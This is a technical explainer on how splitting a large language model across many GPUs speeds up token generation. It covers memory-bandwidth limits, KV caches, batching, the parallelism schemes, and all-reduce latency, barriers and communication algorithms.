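# How far splitting one AI model across many chips can speed it up

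## What has to happen inside the hardware to produce one token?

A large language model is a program that continues a text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Most of the program consists of weights, which are numbers set by training. A mid-sized model has tens of billions of them, and the largest have more than a trillion. Companies run these models on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. They usually spread a large model over several chips, both because the weights often do not fit in one chip's memory and because more chips can produce tokens faster. The hardware has to read the weights from memory to produce a token, and eight chips that each hold an eighth of the weights can finish reading sooner than one chip can. However, the chips have to combine their partial results many times per token, and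 every exchange takes some time however little data it carries. Adding chips shortens the reading but does not shorten the exchanges much, so there is a limit to how fast the model can produce a single answer. That limit depends first on how long the reading takes.

### One token after another

The computation for one token passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in most large models. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the result. Most of the work in both steps is multiplying a list of numbers (the current state of the token) by large matrices of weights. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the layers have to run in order. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Vocabularies typically contain 50,000 to 250,000 tokens, according to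 *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a blog post by the developer of a small inference program called calm. Ordinary software uses these probabilities to pick one token and appends it to the text, and the process starts again at the first layer.

Because of this loop, the model normally can't compute the 101st and 102nd tokens at the same time. The pass that produces token 102 takes token 101 as input, and token 101 does not exist until the previous pass has gone through every layer. Speculative decoding partly avoids this limit by having a smaller model guess several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass.

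A prompt is easier to process than an answer is to generate, because all the prompt's tokens exist before the model starts. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas et al., 2022) therefore analyses two phases separately. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel in a single pass. In decode, it runs in a loop, producing one new token per pass. Prefill determines how long a user waits for the first token, and decode determines the time per output token. For a long answer, decode takes up nearly the whole wait.

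### Reading time and arithmetic time

A GPU does its arithmetic on the processor chip but keeps the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of up to 16 memory dies in the same package as the processor. Bandwidth is the number of bytes this memory can deliver per second. The processor also has a cache, which is much faster than HBM but much too small to hold the weights. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the sizes for Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers. At two bytes per weight, each layer takes up about 1.75 gigabytes, while each GPU has about 50 megabytes of cache. By the time the GPU needs a layer again, the weights of other layers have replaced that layer's weights in the cache, so the GPU reads all the weights from HBM again for every token.

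The arithmetic is slight by comparison. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs 2N operations per token. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, since the chip can work on some weights while it fetches the next, and a pass then takes as long as the slower of the two. For one chip and short texts, Erdil writes the rule as

$$t = \max\left(\frac{p\,N}{B},\ \frac{2\,N\,b}{C}\right)$$

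where t is the time for one pass, p the number of bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, C the number of operations the chip can do per second, and b the number of requests it processes together. For a single request, b is 1.

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. One with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, which just fits in the 80 gigabytes of HBM that NVIDIA lists for its H100 GPU. NVIDIA lists the memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. Rounding that to 3.3, the chip takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights. The pass also requires 140 billion arithmetic operations, which take 0.07 milliseconds at the H100's rate of about 1,979 trillion per second at this precision. (NVIDIA's sheet lists twice that rate, which applies only to matrices with zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip.) The pass takes the longer of the two times,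 21 milliseconds, so one chip produces at most about 47 tokens per second. Its utilisation, the share of its arithmetic capacity that does useful work, is about 0.3%.

Prefill on the same chip is much faster per token. A prompt of 512 tokens needs 512 times the arithmetic of a single token but still only one reading of the weights, so it takes about 36 milliseconds at the full arithmetic rate, while writing 512 tokens takes about 11 seconds.

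The 47 tokens per second is a ceiling, but good software comes fairly close to such limits. *LLM inference speed of light* reports that the program calm reached about 90% of the limit with a 7-billion-weight model on a consumer GPU and about 75% with a different type of model on an H100. At those percentages, the 70-billion-weight example would run at roughly 35 to 42 tokens per second.

Newer chips read memory much faster. NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM at 19.2 terabytes per second, which cuts the reading time in the example to 3.6 milliseconds. Arithmetic speed has grown even more. In the time it takes to read one byte, an H100 can do about 590 operations and a Rubin about 910, but decoding a single request at one byte per weight needs only two operations per byte. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026)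 reports that NVIDIA's 64-bit arithmetic speed grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while bandwidth grew 17-fold, and predicts that the gap will keep widening.

Most large models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. They contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one that has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token. For a single request, the hardware therefore has less to read than in the dense example. It still has to hold all the weights, because the next token may need any of them. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of twenty H100s (DeepSeek stores most of them in half a byte), so such a model needs a group of chips just to hold its weights.

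### The KV cache

For each new token, a GPU reads both the weights and stored data about the earlier tokens. The attention step in each layer compares the current token with every earlier one, which requires two lists of numbers per earlier token, a key and a value. The software keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them on every pass. The cache grows with the text, and in the usual form of attention the GPU rereads all of it for every new token.

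How much that costs depends heavily on the model. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, compare the cache size per token of three models, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the figure for a more recent one. Multiplying by 100,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, and dividing by the bandwidth of one H100 gives the time that the cache adds to every pass:

| Model | Cache per token | Cache at 100,000 tokens | Added reading time |
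|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB | 16 ms |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 33 GB | 10 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB | 2 ms |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB | 0.03 ms |

With a cache like that of Qwen-2.5 72B, the 70-billion-weight model would slow from 47 to about 32 tokens per second at this length. It would also no longer fit on its chip, since 33 gigabytes of cache and 70 of weights exceed the chip's 80 gigabytes. In the last row, layers share one cache, and its entries are stored in four bits. The row leaves out a small, fixed-size cache for the most recent tokens. The time shown is, if anything, too high, because the model reads only selected entries from the main cache. For a model built this way, almost all the data read is again weights, even for very long texts.

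### Batching

Operators use the idle arithmetic units by batching, which means running several requests through the model in one pass. The GPU reads each weight once and applies it to one token from every request. The reading term in Erdil's formula does not contain b, so extra requests add no time until the arithmetic term grows to equal it. On the H100, with one byte per weight, that happens at a batch size of about 300. By the formula, each request would then receive 47 output tokens per second, which is the single-stream speed, and the chip would produce 14,000 per second in total, which is the throughput. Beyond 300 requests, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so each request is served more slowly and the throughput stops rising.

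The KV cache limits this gain, because each request needs its own. The H100 in the example has 10 gigabytes left after storing 70 gigabytes of weights. With a cache the size of Qwen's, that is room for about 15 requests of 2,000 tokens each. Reading the extra 10 gigabytes lengthens the pass to 24 milliseconds, so each user gets 41 tokens per second and the chip produces about 620 in total. Pope and colleagues calculate that for a model of over 500 billion weights with the older, uncompressed form of attention, 512 requests of 2,048 tokens would need a cache of 3 terabytes, three times the size of the model.

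In a mixture-of-experts model, different requests use different experts, so a larger batch makes the hardware read more of the weights. Each expert also processes only a fraction of the batch. As Schreiber points out in *Inference Performance from First Principles*, such a model therefore needs a much larger batch than a dense one before arithmetic becomes the limit.

*SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which have more and faster memory than the H100. Serving 256 requests at once instead of 1 made each user wait more than 3.5 times as long per output token, both for a dense model of 8 billion weights and for a mixture-of-experts model of 397 billion. The machine, however, produced up to about 70 times as many tokens per second. That is usually worthwhile for anyone who pays for the hardware and sells tokens.

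### Why the speed of one answer matters now

Serving many users at once also works well for chatbot users. People read 4 to 7 tokens per second, by the figure that Taneja and colleagues use, so a system that writes 40 is already well ahead of them. Reasoning models changed this because they write out long reasoning before the answer. Agents changed it too, because they repeatedly call tools, read the results and continue. NVIDIA describes agent sessions of hundreds of turns. Nobody reads most of these tokens as they appear. The user waits for the whole task to finish, so any delay per token is multiplied by the number of tokens. A task that needs 100,000 tokens in sequence takes 35 minutes at 47 tokens per second and under two minutes at 1,000, and serving more users at once doesn't make it finish sooner.

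Companies have therefore begun to sell speed separately. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the ordinary output of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second, which happens to be close to the single-chip example. For some of its newer models, Anthropic offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed at twice the price. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes this as the same model in "a faster inference configuration" and places the gain in output tokens per second, meaning in decode. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also advertises up to 2.5 times the speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a service guarantee of more than 80 tokens per second.

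Smaller batches can probably supply part of such a gain, but they can't bring the time per token below the reading time, which is 21 milliseconds in the example. Going lower requires reading fewer bytes or raising the bandwidth, and the direct way to raise the bandwidth is to add chips. Tensor parallelism splits every weight matrix across the chips so that they all work on the same token at once. Eight H100s would then read eight times as fast as one. If they divided the reading perfectly and combined their results instantly, a token would take about 2.7 milliseconds, or about 375 tokens per second. Under the same assumptions, 64 chips would reach 3,000 tokens per second, and the formula puts no limit on adding more.

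Real systems fall well short of this. Taneja and colleagues ran the 8-billion-weight model with software that fuses the whole pass into a single GPU program, which removes much of the other overhead. One GPU took 2.73 milliseconds per token, and eight took 1.43, which is less than twice as fast. Dividing the work perfectly would have cut the time to 0.34 milliseconds. Exchanging partial results took 30% of the time on eight GPUs, or about 0.43 milliseconds, which is more than the entire pass should ideally have taken. A larger model gains more from the same eight chips because it has more reading to divide. How much more depends on how the chips divide the work and what they have to send each other.

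## Which ways of splitting a model speed up a single answer?

Extra chips speed up an answer only if they read different weights for the same token at the same time. Some ways of dividing a model among chips serve other purposes, such as handling more users or fitting a large model into memory.

### Copies and pipelines

Data parallelism puts a full copy of the model on each chip, or on each group of chips, and sends each request to one copy. The copies exchange nothing while generating answers. Eight copies can serve eight times as many users as one, but each answer still comes from a single copy at that copy's speed.

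Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. The dense model from the previous section has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, at one byte per weight, so in a pipeline of eight H100s each chip holds ten layers, or 8.75 gigabytes. The first chip reads its weights in about 2.7 milliseconds and passes the token's state to the second, which does the same. The token must go through all eight stages in order, so the reading takes 21 milliseconds in total, the same as on one chip. At any moment, only one of the eight chips is working on this token.

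The idle chips can work on other requests in the meantime. With eight requests at different stages, all the chips are busy and together produce about 380 tokens per second, but each user still gets 47 per second. Data parallelism, with a full copy of the model on each of the eight chips, would do equally well, so Erdil sees little reason to use pipelines for inference when it is available. A pipeline's advantage is that it leaves more memory for KV caches, with 71 gigabytes free on a chip that holds an eighth of this model, compared with 10 on a chip that holds a full copy.

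*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this extra room helps, using a simulator of eight-GPU AMD machines checked against real hardware. Its larger test model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion weights. An eight-stage pipeline let each GPU run batches of 512 requests instead of 32. Throughput rose only 1.35-fold, because arithmetic had become the limit, and each decoding pass took 4.24 times as long. The pipeline hands data from one stage to the next only seven times per pass, and this took less than 0.5% of the prefill time even over slow links.

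A pipeline can indirectly speed up a single answer when each chip's memory is too small for the model. By Erdil's reasoning, this rarely matters on NVIDIA hardware. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of its memory, so in any setup faster than about 41 tokens per second, each chip reads less than 80 gigabytes per token, and what it reads fits in its memory. (This assumes that a chip reads everything it stores, which isn't true of a mixture-of-experts model serving one request.) Some specialised chips, however, keep the weights in on-chip SRAM, which is much faster than HBM but holds only a few hundred megabytes. A pipeline lets many of these chips share one model. Each token still passes through every layer in turn, but the chips read the weights from faster memory.

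### Tensor parallelism

In tensor parallelism, which splits every weight matrix across the chips, the way engineers make the cuts determines how often the chips need each other's results. The feed-forward step shows why. It multiplies the state of the token, x, by a first matrix A, applies a simple function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B. Real models have thousands of numbers where this example has two:

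$$x=(1,\ 2),\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2&1\\1&-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

On one chip, x times A gives (3, −1, 2, 3). If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, the result is (3, 0, 2, 3), and multiplying that by B gives (6, 5).

Two chips can share this work. Chip 1 takes the left two columns of A and the top two rows of B, and chip 2 takes the rest. Chip 1 computes (3, −1), which the function changes to (3, 0), and multiplies that by its rows of B to get (3, 0). Chip 2 computes (2, 3), which the function leaves unchanged, and multiplies that by its rows of B to get (3, 5). The two results add up to (6, 5), the correct answer. Each chip reads half of each matrix. The chips exchange nothing between the two multiplications, because each chip's columns of A produce exactly the numbers that its rows of B are multiplied by. They only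 exchange data for the final addition, using an all-reduce, in which every chip contributes its partial result and receives the sum required for the next step.

Cutting A by rows would not work as well. Chip 1 would compute (1, 1, 2, 1) from the first number of x, and chip 2 would compute (2, −2, 0, 2) from the second. The second entries, 1 and −2, add up to −1, which the function should turn into 0. If each chip applied the function to its own part before adding, they would get 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The chips would therefore need an extra exchange to add their parts before applying the function.

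Attention splits similarly. It consists of many heads, each of which independently compares the current token with the earlier ones. Each chip takes some of the heads, along with the matching columns of the matrices that feed them and the matching rows of the output matrix that follows. (Topcu and colleagues describe the same split with "rows" and "columns" swapped, because they write the weight matrix to the left of the state.) Attention therefore also ends in one all-reduce, so each layer has two. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so its chips perform 252 all-reduces per token. Each one carries little data, because the state is a list of 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes each.

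Topcu and colleagues simulated Llama 3.1 405B with 256 requests per batch. Splitting every matrix over eight GPUs, which is called tensor parallelism, made decoding 1.62 times as fast as arranging the same GPUs in two pipeline stages of four. Four GPUs with tensor parallelism alone were marginally faster than the two-stage pipeline, so adding a second stage of four GPUs did not speed up decoding. Splitting over eight GPUs instead of two made decoding 2.81 times as fast, with four times the hardware. These ratios are approximate because the simulator was less accurate for decoding with eight GPUs than for prefill, where its average error was 17%.

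### Dividing the KV cache

Splitting by heads also divides the KV cache, but only across as many GPUs as there are sets of keys and values. In most models, several heads share one set to save memory. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 attention heads but only 8 sets. With eight GPUs, each stores and reads one set. With 64 GPUs, each has two attention heads and still needs a full set, so eight GPUs store identical copies of each set.

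At 100,000 tokens, reading this model's cache takes 16 milliseconds on one H100 and 2 milliseconds on eight. Going from eight to 64 would cut the time to read the weights eightfold, but reading the cache would still take 2 milliseconds. Splitting the heads helps even less with cache reading in models with latent attention, such as DeepSeek's, because all their heads share a single compressed entry per token. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026) explains that every head in GLM-5.3 needs the whole entry, so splitting the heads does not shrink the cache on any GPU.

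Context parallelism avoids the copies by dividing the cache by position in the text. One GPU keeps the entries for the first stretch of text, another those for the next, and so on. Attention computes a weighted average over all earlier tokens, and GPUs can assemble such an average exactly from averages over parts. If GPU j finds the average o_j over its own stretch, with total weight Z_j, the full result is

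$$o=\frac{\sum_j Z_j\,o_j}{\sum_j Z_j}$$

The GPUs only have to exchange these averages and totals, whose size does not depend on the length of the text.

*Helix Parallelism* (Bhatia, More and colleagues, 2025) combines this with tensor parallelism on the same GPUs. Each GPU first runs attention over its part of the cache. An all-to-all exchange, in which every GPU sends a different piece to every other, then delivers the partial averages to the GPUs that combine them. All the GPUs then work as one tensor-parallel group, with one all-reduce after the attention output matrix and another after the feed-forward step. New cache entries go to one GPU for, say, 16 tokens and then to the next, so that the parts grow evenly. Besides adding an exchange, the method makes GPUs that share a cache read some attention weights in duplicate, because each computes the queries, keys and values for itself.

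Bhatia and colleagues at NVIDIA simulated this on up to 64 GPUs of a GB200 NVL72 rack with texts of a million tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which has latent attention, wrote up to 1.5 times as fast for each user as it did with the best older method. Llama 405B gained only 13%, probably because ordinary tensor parallelism already divides its cache eight ways. Part of the benefit comes from sending one request's results while computing another's. A request running alone can't do this, so it would have to wait for the whole exchange.

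Measurements of single layers of Llama 3.1 405B on H100s in *Decode Token Parallelism* (2026) also support treating the two steps differently. With eight GPUs and 32,000 tokens of text, going from 1 to 128 requests made the feed-forward step take 1.24 times as long and attention 22 times as long, since every request brings its own cache. Splitting the feed-forward step more widely, so that each GPU had an eighth of the computation, made it 55% slower. The paper therefore recommends keeping tensor parallelism among GPUs joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection, and spreading attention over further GPUs in another way. *Starscream* (2026) applies context parallelism within AMD GPUs. Operators can partition these into 64 virtual GPUs per machine, far more than the number of sets of keys and values in most models.

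Context parallelism does little to speed up a single stream when the cache is small. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 100,000 tokens, dividing the main cache among eight H100s would save only about 24 microseconds per token. If the split added an exchange between chips in each of several dozen layers, each exchange would have to take less than a microsecond for the split to save any time.

### Two, three or four exchanges per layer

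Researchers disagree on how many exchanges a layer needs, mostly because they assume different splits. Taneja and colleagues count two, for the simple split by heads and columns. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, count three, because they also divide the KV cache by position, as Helix does. Erdil counts four, because he assumes large groups of chips that split each matrix along both dimensions.

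With 64 chips and the simple split, all 64 take part in every all-reduce. If the chips form an eight-by-eight grid and each takes one block of every matrix, each sum involves only about eight chips. Erdil finds that nearly square blocks are best for both memory traffic and network traffic when the group of chips is large. However, this split also cuts every matrix by rows, so every multiplication ends in a sum, as in the failed split above. A layer has four multiplications in sequence: one that produces the queries, keys and values, one after attention, and two in the feed-forward step.

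For Llama 3.1 405B the counts work out as follows. The last column divides one millisecond, the time per token at 1,000 tokens per second, by the number of exchanges:

| Split | Used by | Exchanges per layer | Exchanges per token | Time for each at 1,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By heads and columns | Taneja and colleagues | 2 | 252 | 4.0 µs |
| With the cache also divided by position | Davies and colleagues | 3 | 378 | 2.6 µs |
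| Matrices cut along both dimensions | Erdil | 4 | 504 | 2.0 µs |

The chips also have to do their reading within those microseconds. The number of exchanges alone does not determine which split is faster, since four exchanges among eight chips may take less time than two among 64. Erdil notes that a small group can use the simpler split and needs fewer than four exchanges.

### Expert parallelism

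In the feed-forward step of a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few experts to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 out of 256 in most of its layers, and also has one shared expert that processes every token. *RaMP* (2026) compares two ways to place the experts on GPUs. Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every expert, while expert parallelism gives each GPU some whole experts, such as 32 of the 256 when there are eight GPUs.

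*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes the usual form of expert parallelism, in which attention is data-parallel and each GPU holds its own requests. After the router chooses experts for each token, a dispatch exchange sends the token's state to the GPUs that hold those experts. Those GPUs run the experts, and a combine exchange returns the results to the original GPU, which adds them up.

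Erdil calls expert parallelism "enormously cheaper" than tensor parallelism in communication. A DeepSeek-V3 token goes to at most eight GPUs, whether the group has 16 or 256, so the data sent per token stops growing as the group gets larger. Taneja and colleagues reject expert parallelism for fast single answers because it loads the GPUs unevenly, leaving part of their bandwidth unused.

For a single request, the objection from Taneja and colleagues matters more, because one token's state is so small that the fixed delay of an exchange outweighs the time to transfer the data. Erdil compares data volumes, which become important when many requests share a pass. Erdil accepts that wider expert parallelism may add delay on some networks, and *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) states that dispatch and combine take longer as experts and GPUs are added.

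The load is most uneven with one request, because only the GPUs that hold the chosen experts read any expert weights. Suppose eight GPUs hold 32 experts each and the router picks eight experts at random. The chance that each GPU has exactly one of them is about 0.3%. On average, the busiest GPU has 2.6, and two or three GPUs have none. With tensor parallelism, each GPU would read an eighth of all eight chosen experts, which is as much data as one whole expert. Reading the experts therefore takes about 2.6 times as long with expert parallelism. One expert of DeepSeek-V3 has about 44 million weights, which an H100 reads in 13 microseconds at one byte each and full memory bandwidth. Expert parallelism therefore adds about 1.2 milliseconds per token over the model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers.

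Adding more GPUs can't remove this problem. With 256 GPUs and one expert on each, eight GPUs would each read a whole expert while the other 248 had nothing to read. Data-parallel attention is even more uneven, since one GPU would do all the attention work for a single request.

Operators can split attention across GPUs with tensor parallelism but keep each expert whole on one GPU. As *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains, every GPU then already has the token's state and makes the same routing decision, so the token doesn't need to be sent to the GPUs that hold its experts. Each GPU runs whichever chosen experts it holds, and an all-reduce adds up the results. This speeds up attention, but it gives up the saving in communication, and the GPUs still wait for the busiest one.

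Slicing the experts also makes the GPUs less efficient, because it leaves each one with narrow matrices. The experts of Qwen3.5-35B, for example, are only 512 columns wide, so each GPU in a group of eight would get 64 columns of each expert. The calculation above leaves out this inefficiency, as well as fixed delays that do not depend on the amount of data. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) found that the number of bytes read does not fully explain how long a pass takes at batch size 1, and that the error was largest for a model with small experts. A real system therefore probably loses less time than the factor of 2.6 implies.

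With more requests, the reading evens out. If a model has s times as many experts as it uses per token, and b requests choose independently, Erdil gives the expected share of experts that the hardware has to read as

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)^{b}$$

For DeepSeek-V3, s is 32. One request needs 3% of the experts, 8 requests need 22%, and 64 need 87%, at which point every GPU reads most of what it holds. (The model of Davies and colleagues has the hardware read all the weights even for one request. It therefore puts DeepSeek-V3 at 52 tokens per second on eight chips, behind the 86 of Llama 405B, even though DeepSeek-V3 uses far fewer weights per token.)

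*TEMPO* (2026) found that a GPU takes about the same time to run one expert of DeepSeek-V3's size on any number of tokens up to about 156, because reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators often even out the load by copying popular experts to several GPUs and dividing the tokens evenly among the copies, but below that point this can slow the model. In tests with Qwen3-30B, *Efficient MoE Serving in the Memory-Bound Regime* (2025) found that this method cut prefill time by up to 17%, but made GPUs read more experts per batch during decoding.

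### Comparisons on the same hardware

NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries* describes tuning DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, for one request at a time on eight B200 GPUs. Attention was tensor-parallel throughout. The engineers started by keeping each expert whole on one GPU, which gave 249 tokens per second. Splitting each expert across a pair of GPUs raised the speed to 253. Splitting each expert across four GPUs, in two groups of four, raised it to 299, although that step also introduced faster code for running the experts. NVIDIA found this last layout the best of those it tried. If experts were chosen at random and each pass processed one token, the busiest GPU in this layout would read the equivalent of about 1.3 experts, which is close to an even split. The slices are also twice as wide as with eight-way slicing. The actual runs used speculative decoding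 and processed about four tokens per pass, so more experts were active and the load was probably more even to begin with, when each GPU held whole experts.

*Moebius* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared four layouts of Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion weights, on eight H200s. The layouts paired tensor-parallel or data-parallel attention with sliced or whole experts, and the batches ranged from 8 to 2,048 requests. Tensor parallelism for both parts was 1.5 times as fast as the usual form of expert parallelism at small batches, while the usual form was 1.5 times as fast at large ones. Their speeds were equal at a batch size between 128 and 256, and neither of the other two combinations was the fastest at any batch size. The paper did not test a batch of one, but both problems described above, idle GPUs and the fixed delay of small exchanges, should be greater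 there than at a batch of 8.

They attribute the result partly to communication. The all-reduce in tensor parallelism carries the state of every request to every GPU, so its traffic grows with the batch, while the dispatch step in expert parallelism has a minimum delay that dominates when the batch is small. Their system can switch between the two layouts in 215 to 434 milliseconds without dropping requests in progress, so an operator can use expert parallelism at busy times and tensor parallelism when few requests remain.

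## How long does it take a group of chips to combine their partial results?

When eight GPUs share a layer by tensor parallelism, each all-reduce adds up eight lists of partial results, one from each GPU. In a model such as Llama 3.1 70B, a list has 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink, so sending 16 kilobytes takes about 0.04 microseconds. In practice, an all-reduce this small takes about 2.4 to 11 microseconds, depending mostly on the software. Nearly all of that is synchronisation latency, the fixed time an exchange takes however little data it carries.

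These times apply within a scale-up group, where NVLink or similar links let each chip read and write the others' memory directly. Exchanges between servers over an ordinary network take longer.

### Fixed cost and cost per byte

The usual model of an exchange is a straight line:

$$T=a+bS$$

S is the number of bytes, b the time per byte, and a the time that even a nearly empty message takes. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm*, use this model to choose between different ways of running an all-reduce. Their communication library, also called flash-comm, gave these times on eight B300s, which are newer NVIDIA chips than the H100 and H200:

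| Data in each GPU's list | Time for the all-reduce |
|---|---|
| 1 KB | 3.33 µs |
| 128 KB | 4.74 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.08 µs |
| 4 MB | 14.78 µs |
| 16 MB | 42.48 µs |

Between 4 and 16 megabytes, each extra megabyte takes about 2.3 microseconds. At that rate, the 16 kilobytes of a single request add 0.04 microseconds to a fixed cost of more than 3. Links twice as fast would save this request about 0.02 microseconds per exchange. With 64 requests in a batch, the GPUs exchange a megabyte, and about half the time depends on the amount of data. (One line does not fit the whole table, because the library changes its method as messages grow, and each method has its own a and b.)

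The fixed cost depends largely on how many messages have to follow one another. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, give the model in a form that shows this:

$$T=p\,\alpha+q\,S\,\beta$$

Here α is the start-up delay of one message and β is the time per byte on the link. The all-reduce algorithm determines p, the number of messages sent one after another, and q, which reflects how much data each GPU must send. For a single request, the best algorithm is usually one with a small p, even if it sends more data than necessary.

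### Ring, one-shot and two-shot

The ring algorithm instead arranges N GPUs in a circle and cuts each list into N pieces. At every step, each GPU passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After N − 1 steps, every GPU has one finished piece of the sum, and another N − 1 steps carry the finished pieces around the circle. However large the group, each GPU sends less than twice as much data as its list contains, which suits the large exchanges of training. But eight GPUs need 14 consecutive steps. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a delay of about 1 to 6 microseconds per step in NVIDIA's standard communication library, NCCL, depending on the protocol. Even with the fastest protocol, 14 steps would take around 14 microseconds.

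In a one-shot all-reduce, every GPU gets the complete lists of all the others and adds them up itself. This takes one step, but each GPU in a group of eight receives seven complete lists. A two-shot all-reduce splits the adding among the GPUs. The first GPU collects the first eighth of every list and adds those up, the second GPU does the same with the second eighth, and so on. Each GPU then sends its finished eighth to all the others. This takes two steps and moves no more data than the ring.

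NVIDIA's NVSwitch, a switch that connects the GPUs, can copy one message to every GPU in the group (multicast). It can also add up numbers from all the GPUs and deliver only the sum. NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot* describes a two-shot method that uses multicast for the second step and is up to three times as fast as the ring. If the switch also does the addition, each GPU receives only as many bytes as one list contains.

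For eight GPUs and a 16-kilobyte list, the methods compare as follows. The last row is a one-shot method that Taneja and colleagues introduced in *SiFAR* and called redundant pull, in which every GPU has the switch add up the whole list for it:

| Method | Steps in sequence | Sent by each GPU | Received by each GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 14 | 28 KB | 28 KB |
| One-shot | 1 | 112 KB | 112 KB |
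| Two-shot | 2 | 28 KB | 28 KB |
| Two-shot, adding in the switch | 2 | 18 KB | 16 KB |
| Redundant pull | 1 | 128 KB | 16 KB |

A method with more steps can still be faster. Taneja and colleagues timed the data transfer alone for 8-kilobyte lists on eight H200s. One-shot took 4.01 microseconds, while two-shot with the switch, which has an extra step, took 1.96. Each chip receives 48 kilobytes more in one-shot, but the links could carry that in about 0.1 microseconds. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the work of fetching seven separate lists and adding them up.

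The one-shot method avoids much of this delay if each GPU writes its list directly into the others' memory. The data then makes only a one-way trip, though each GPU needs space for the incoming lists. In the version that Taneja and colleagues timed, each GPU fetches the lists, so a request has to reach the other GPU before the data can travel back. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, used direct writes and found their one-shot version the fastest for small messages in groups of 2 to 64 GPUs. On four GPUs of a GB200 system, it took 2.37 microseconds on average for small messages, compared with 11.0 for NCCL's ring.

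### Barriers

A GPU that fetches another's partial results must wait until the other GPU has finished writing them. It also must not overwrite its own results until all the others have read them. Most software ensures both with barriers. At a barrier, each GPU sends a short signal, or flag, to every other GPU and waits until it has received one from each of them. A typical all-reduce has one barrier before the data transfer and one after it.

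For small messages, the barriers can take longer than the transfer. Taneja and colleagues ran the all-reduce code from vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, on H200s with and without barriers. For lists of 8 to 32 kilobytes, barriers accounted for 32 to 50% of the time in the one-shot version and 49 to 62% in the two-shot version. With eight GPUs and 8-kilobyte lists, the two-shot version took 5.11 microseconds, of which barriers took 3.15.

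Wang and colleagues compared the time for a single barrier with the time for a complete all-reduce of 1 kilobyte on eight GPUs:

| GPU | One barrier | All-reduce of 1 KB |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.66 µs | 2.54 µs |
| H200 | 1.87 µs | 2.46 µs |
| B300 | 4.33 µs | 3.33 µs |

Flash-comm's all-reduce can be faster than a barrier because it doesn't use one. The B300 is the newest of the three chips and the slowest on both measures, even though Wang and colleagues found that it could write data to other GPUs about 1.8 times as fast as the H100. This suggests that the B300's generation improved b but not a.

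The B300's barrier time may depend as much on the code as on the chip. Shen and colleagues measured barriers on GB200 systems, whose GPUs belong to the same generation as the B300, and each took a little more than 1 microsecond on four GPUs. They used NCCL's barrier with a looser rule about the order in which memory writes become visible, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Exchanges without barriers

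A GPU can skip the first barrier if the data itself shows that it has arrived. NCCL's low-latency protocol, LL, does this by sending 4 bytes of data and a 4-byte flag in a single write that the hardware does not split. The receiving GPU keeps checking the flag and uses the data as soon as the flag changes. Hu and colleagues put the delay at about 1 microsecond per step, compared with 6 for NCCL's ordinary protocol, which waits for memory writes to complete in order. However, the flags take up at least half of the bandwidth. A variant called LL128 sends 120 bytes of data with an 8-byte flag, which wastes much less bandwidth but takes about 2 microseconds per step.

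Another way to detect that data has arrived is to fill the receiving memory beforehand with a special value, called a sentinel, and wait for it to change. This adds nothing to the message, but the receiver has to restore the sentinel afterwards, and the software has to make sure that no real result equals it. Flash-comm uses sentinels for most message sizes and numbered packets for smaller messages between two B300s.

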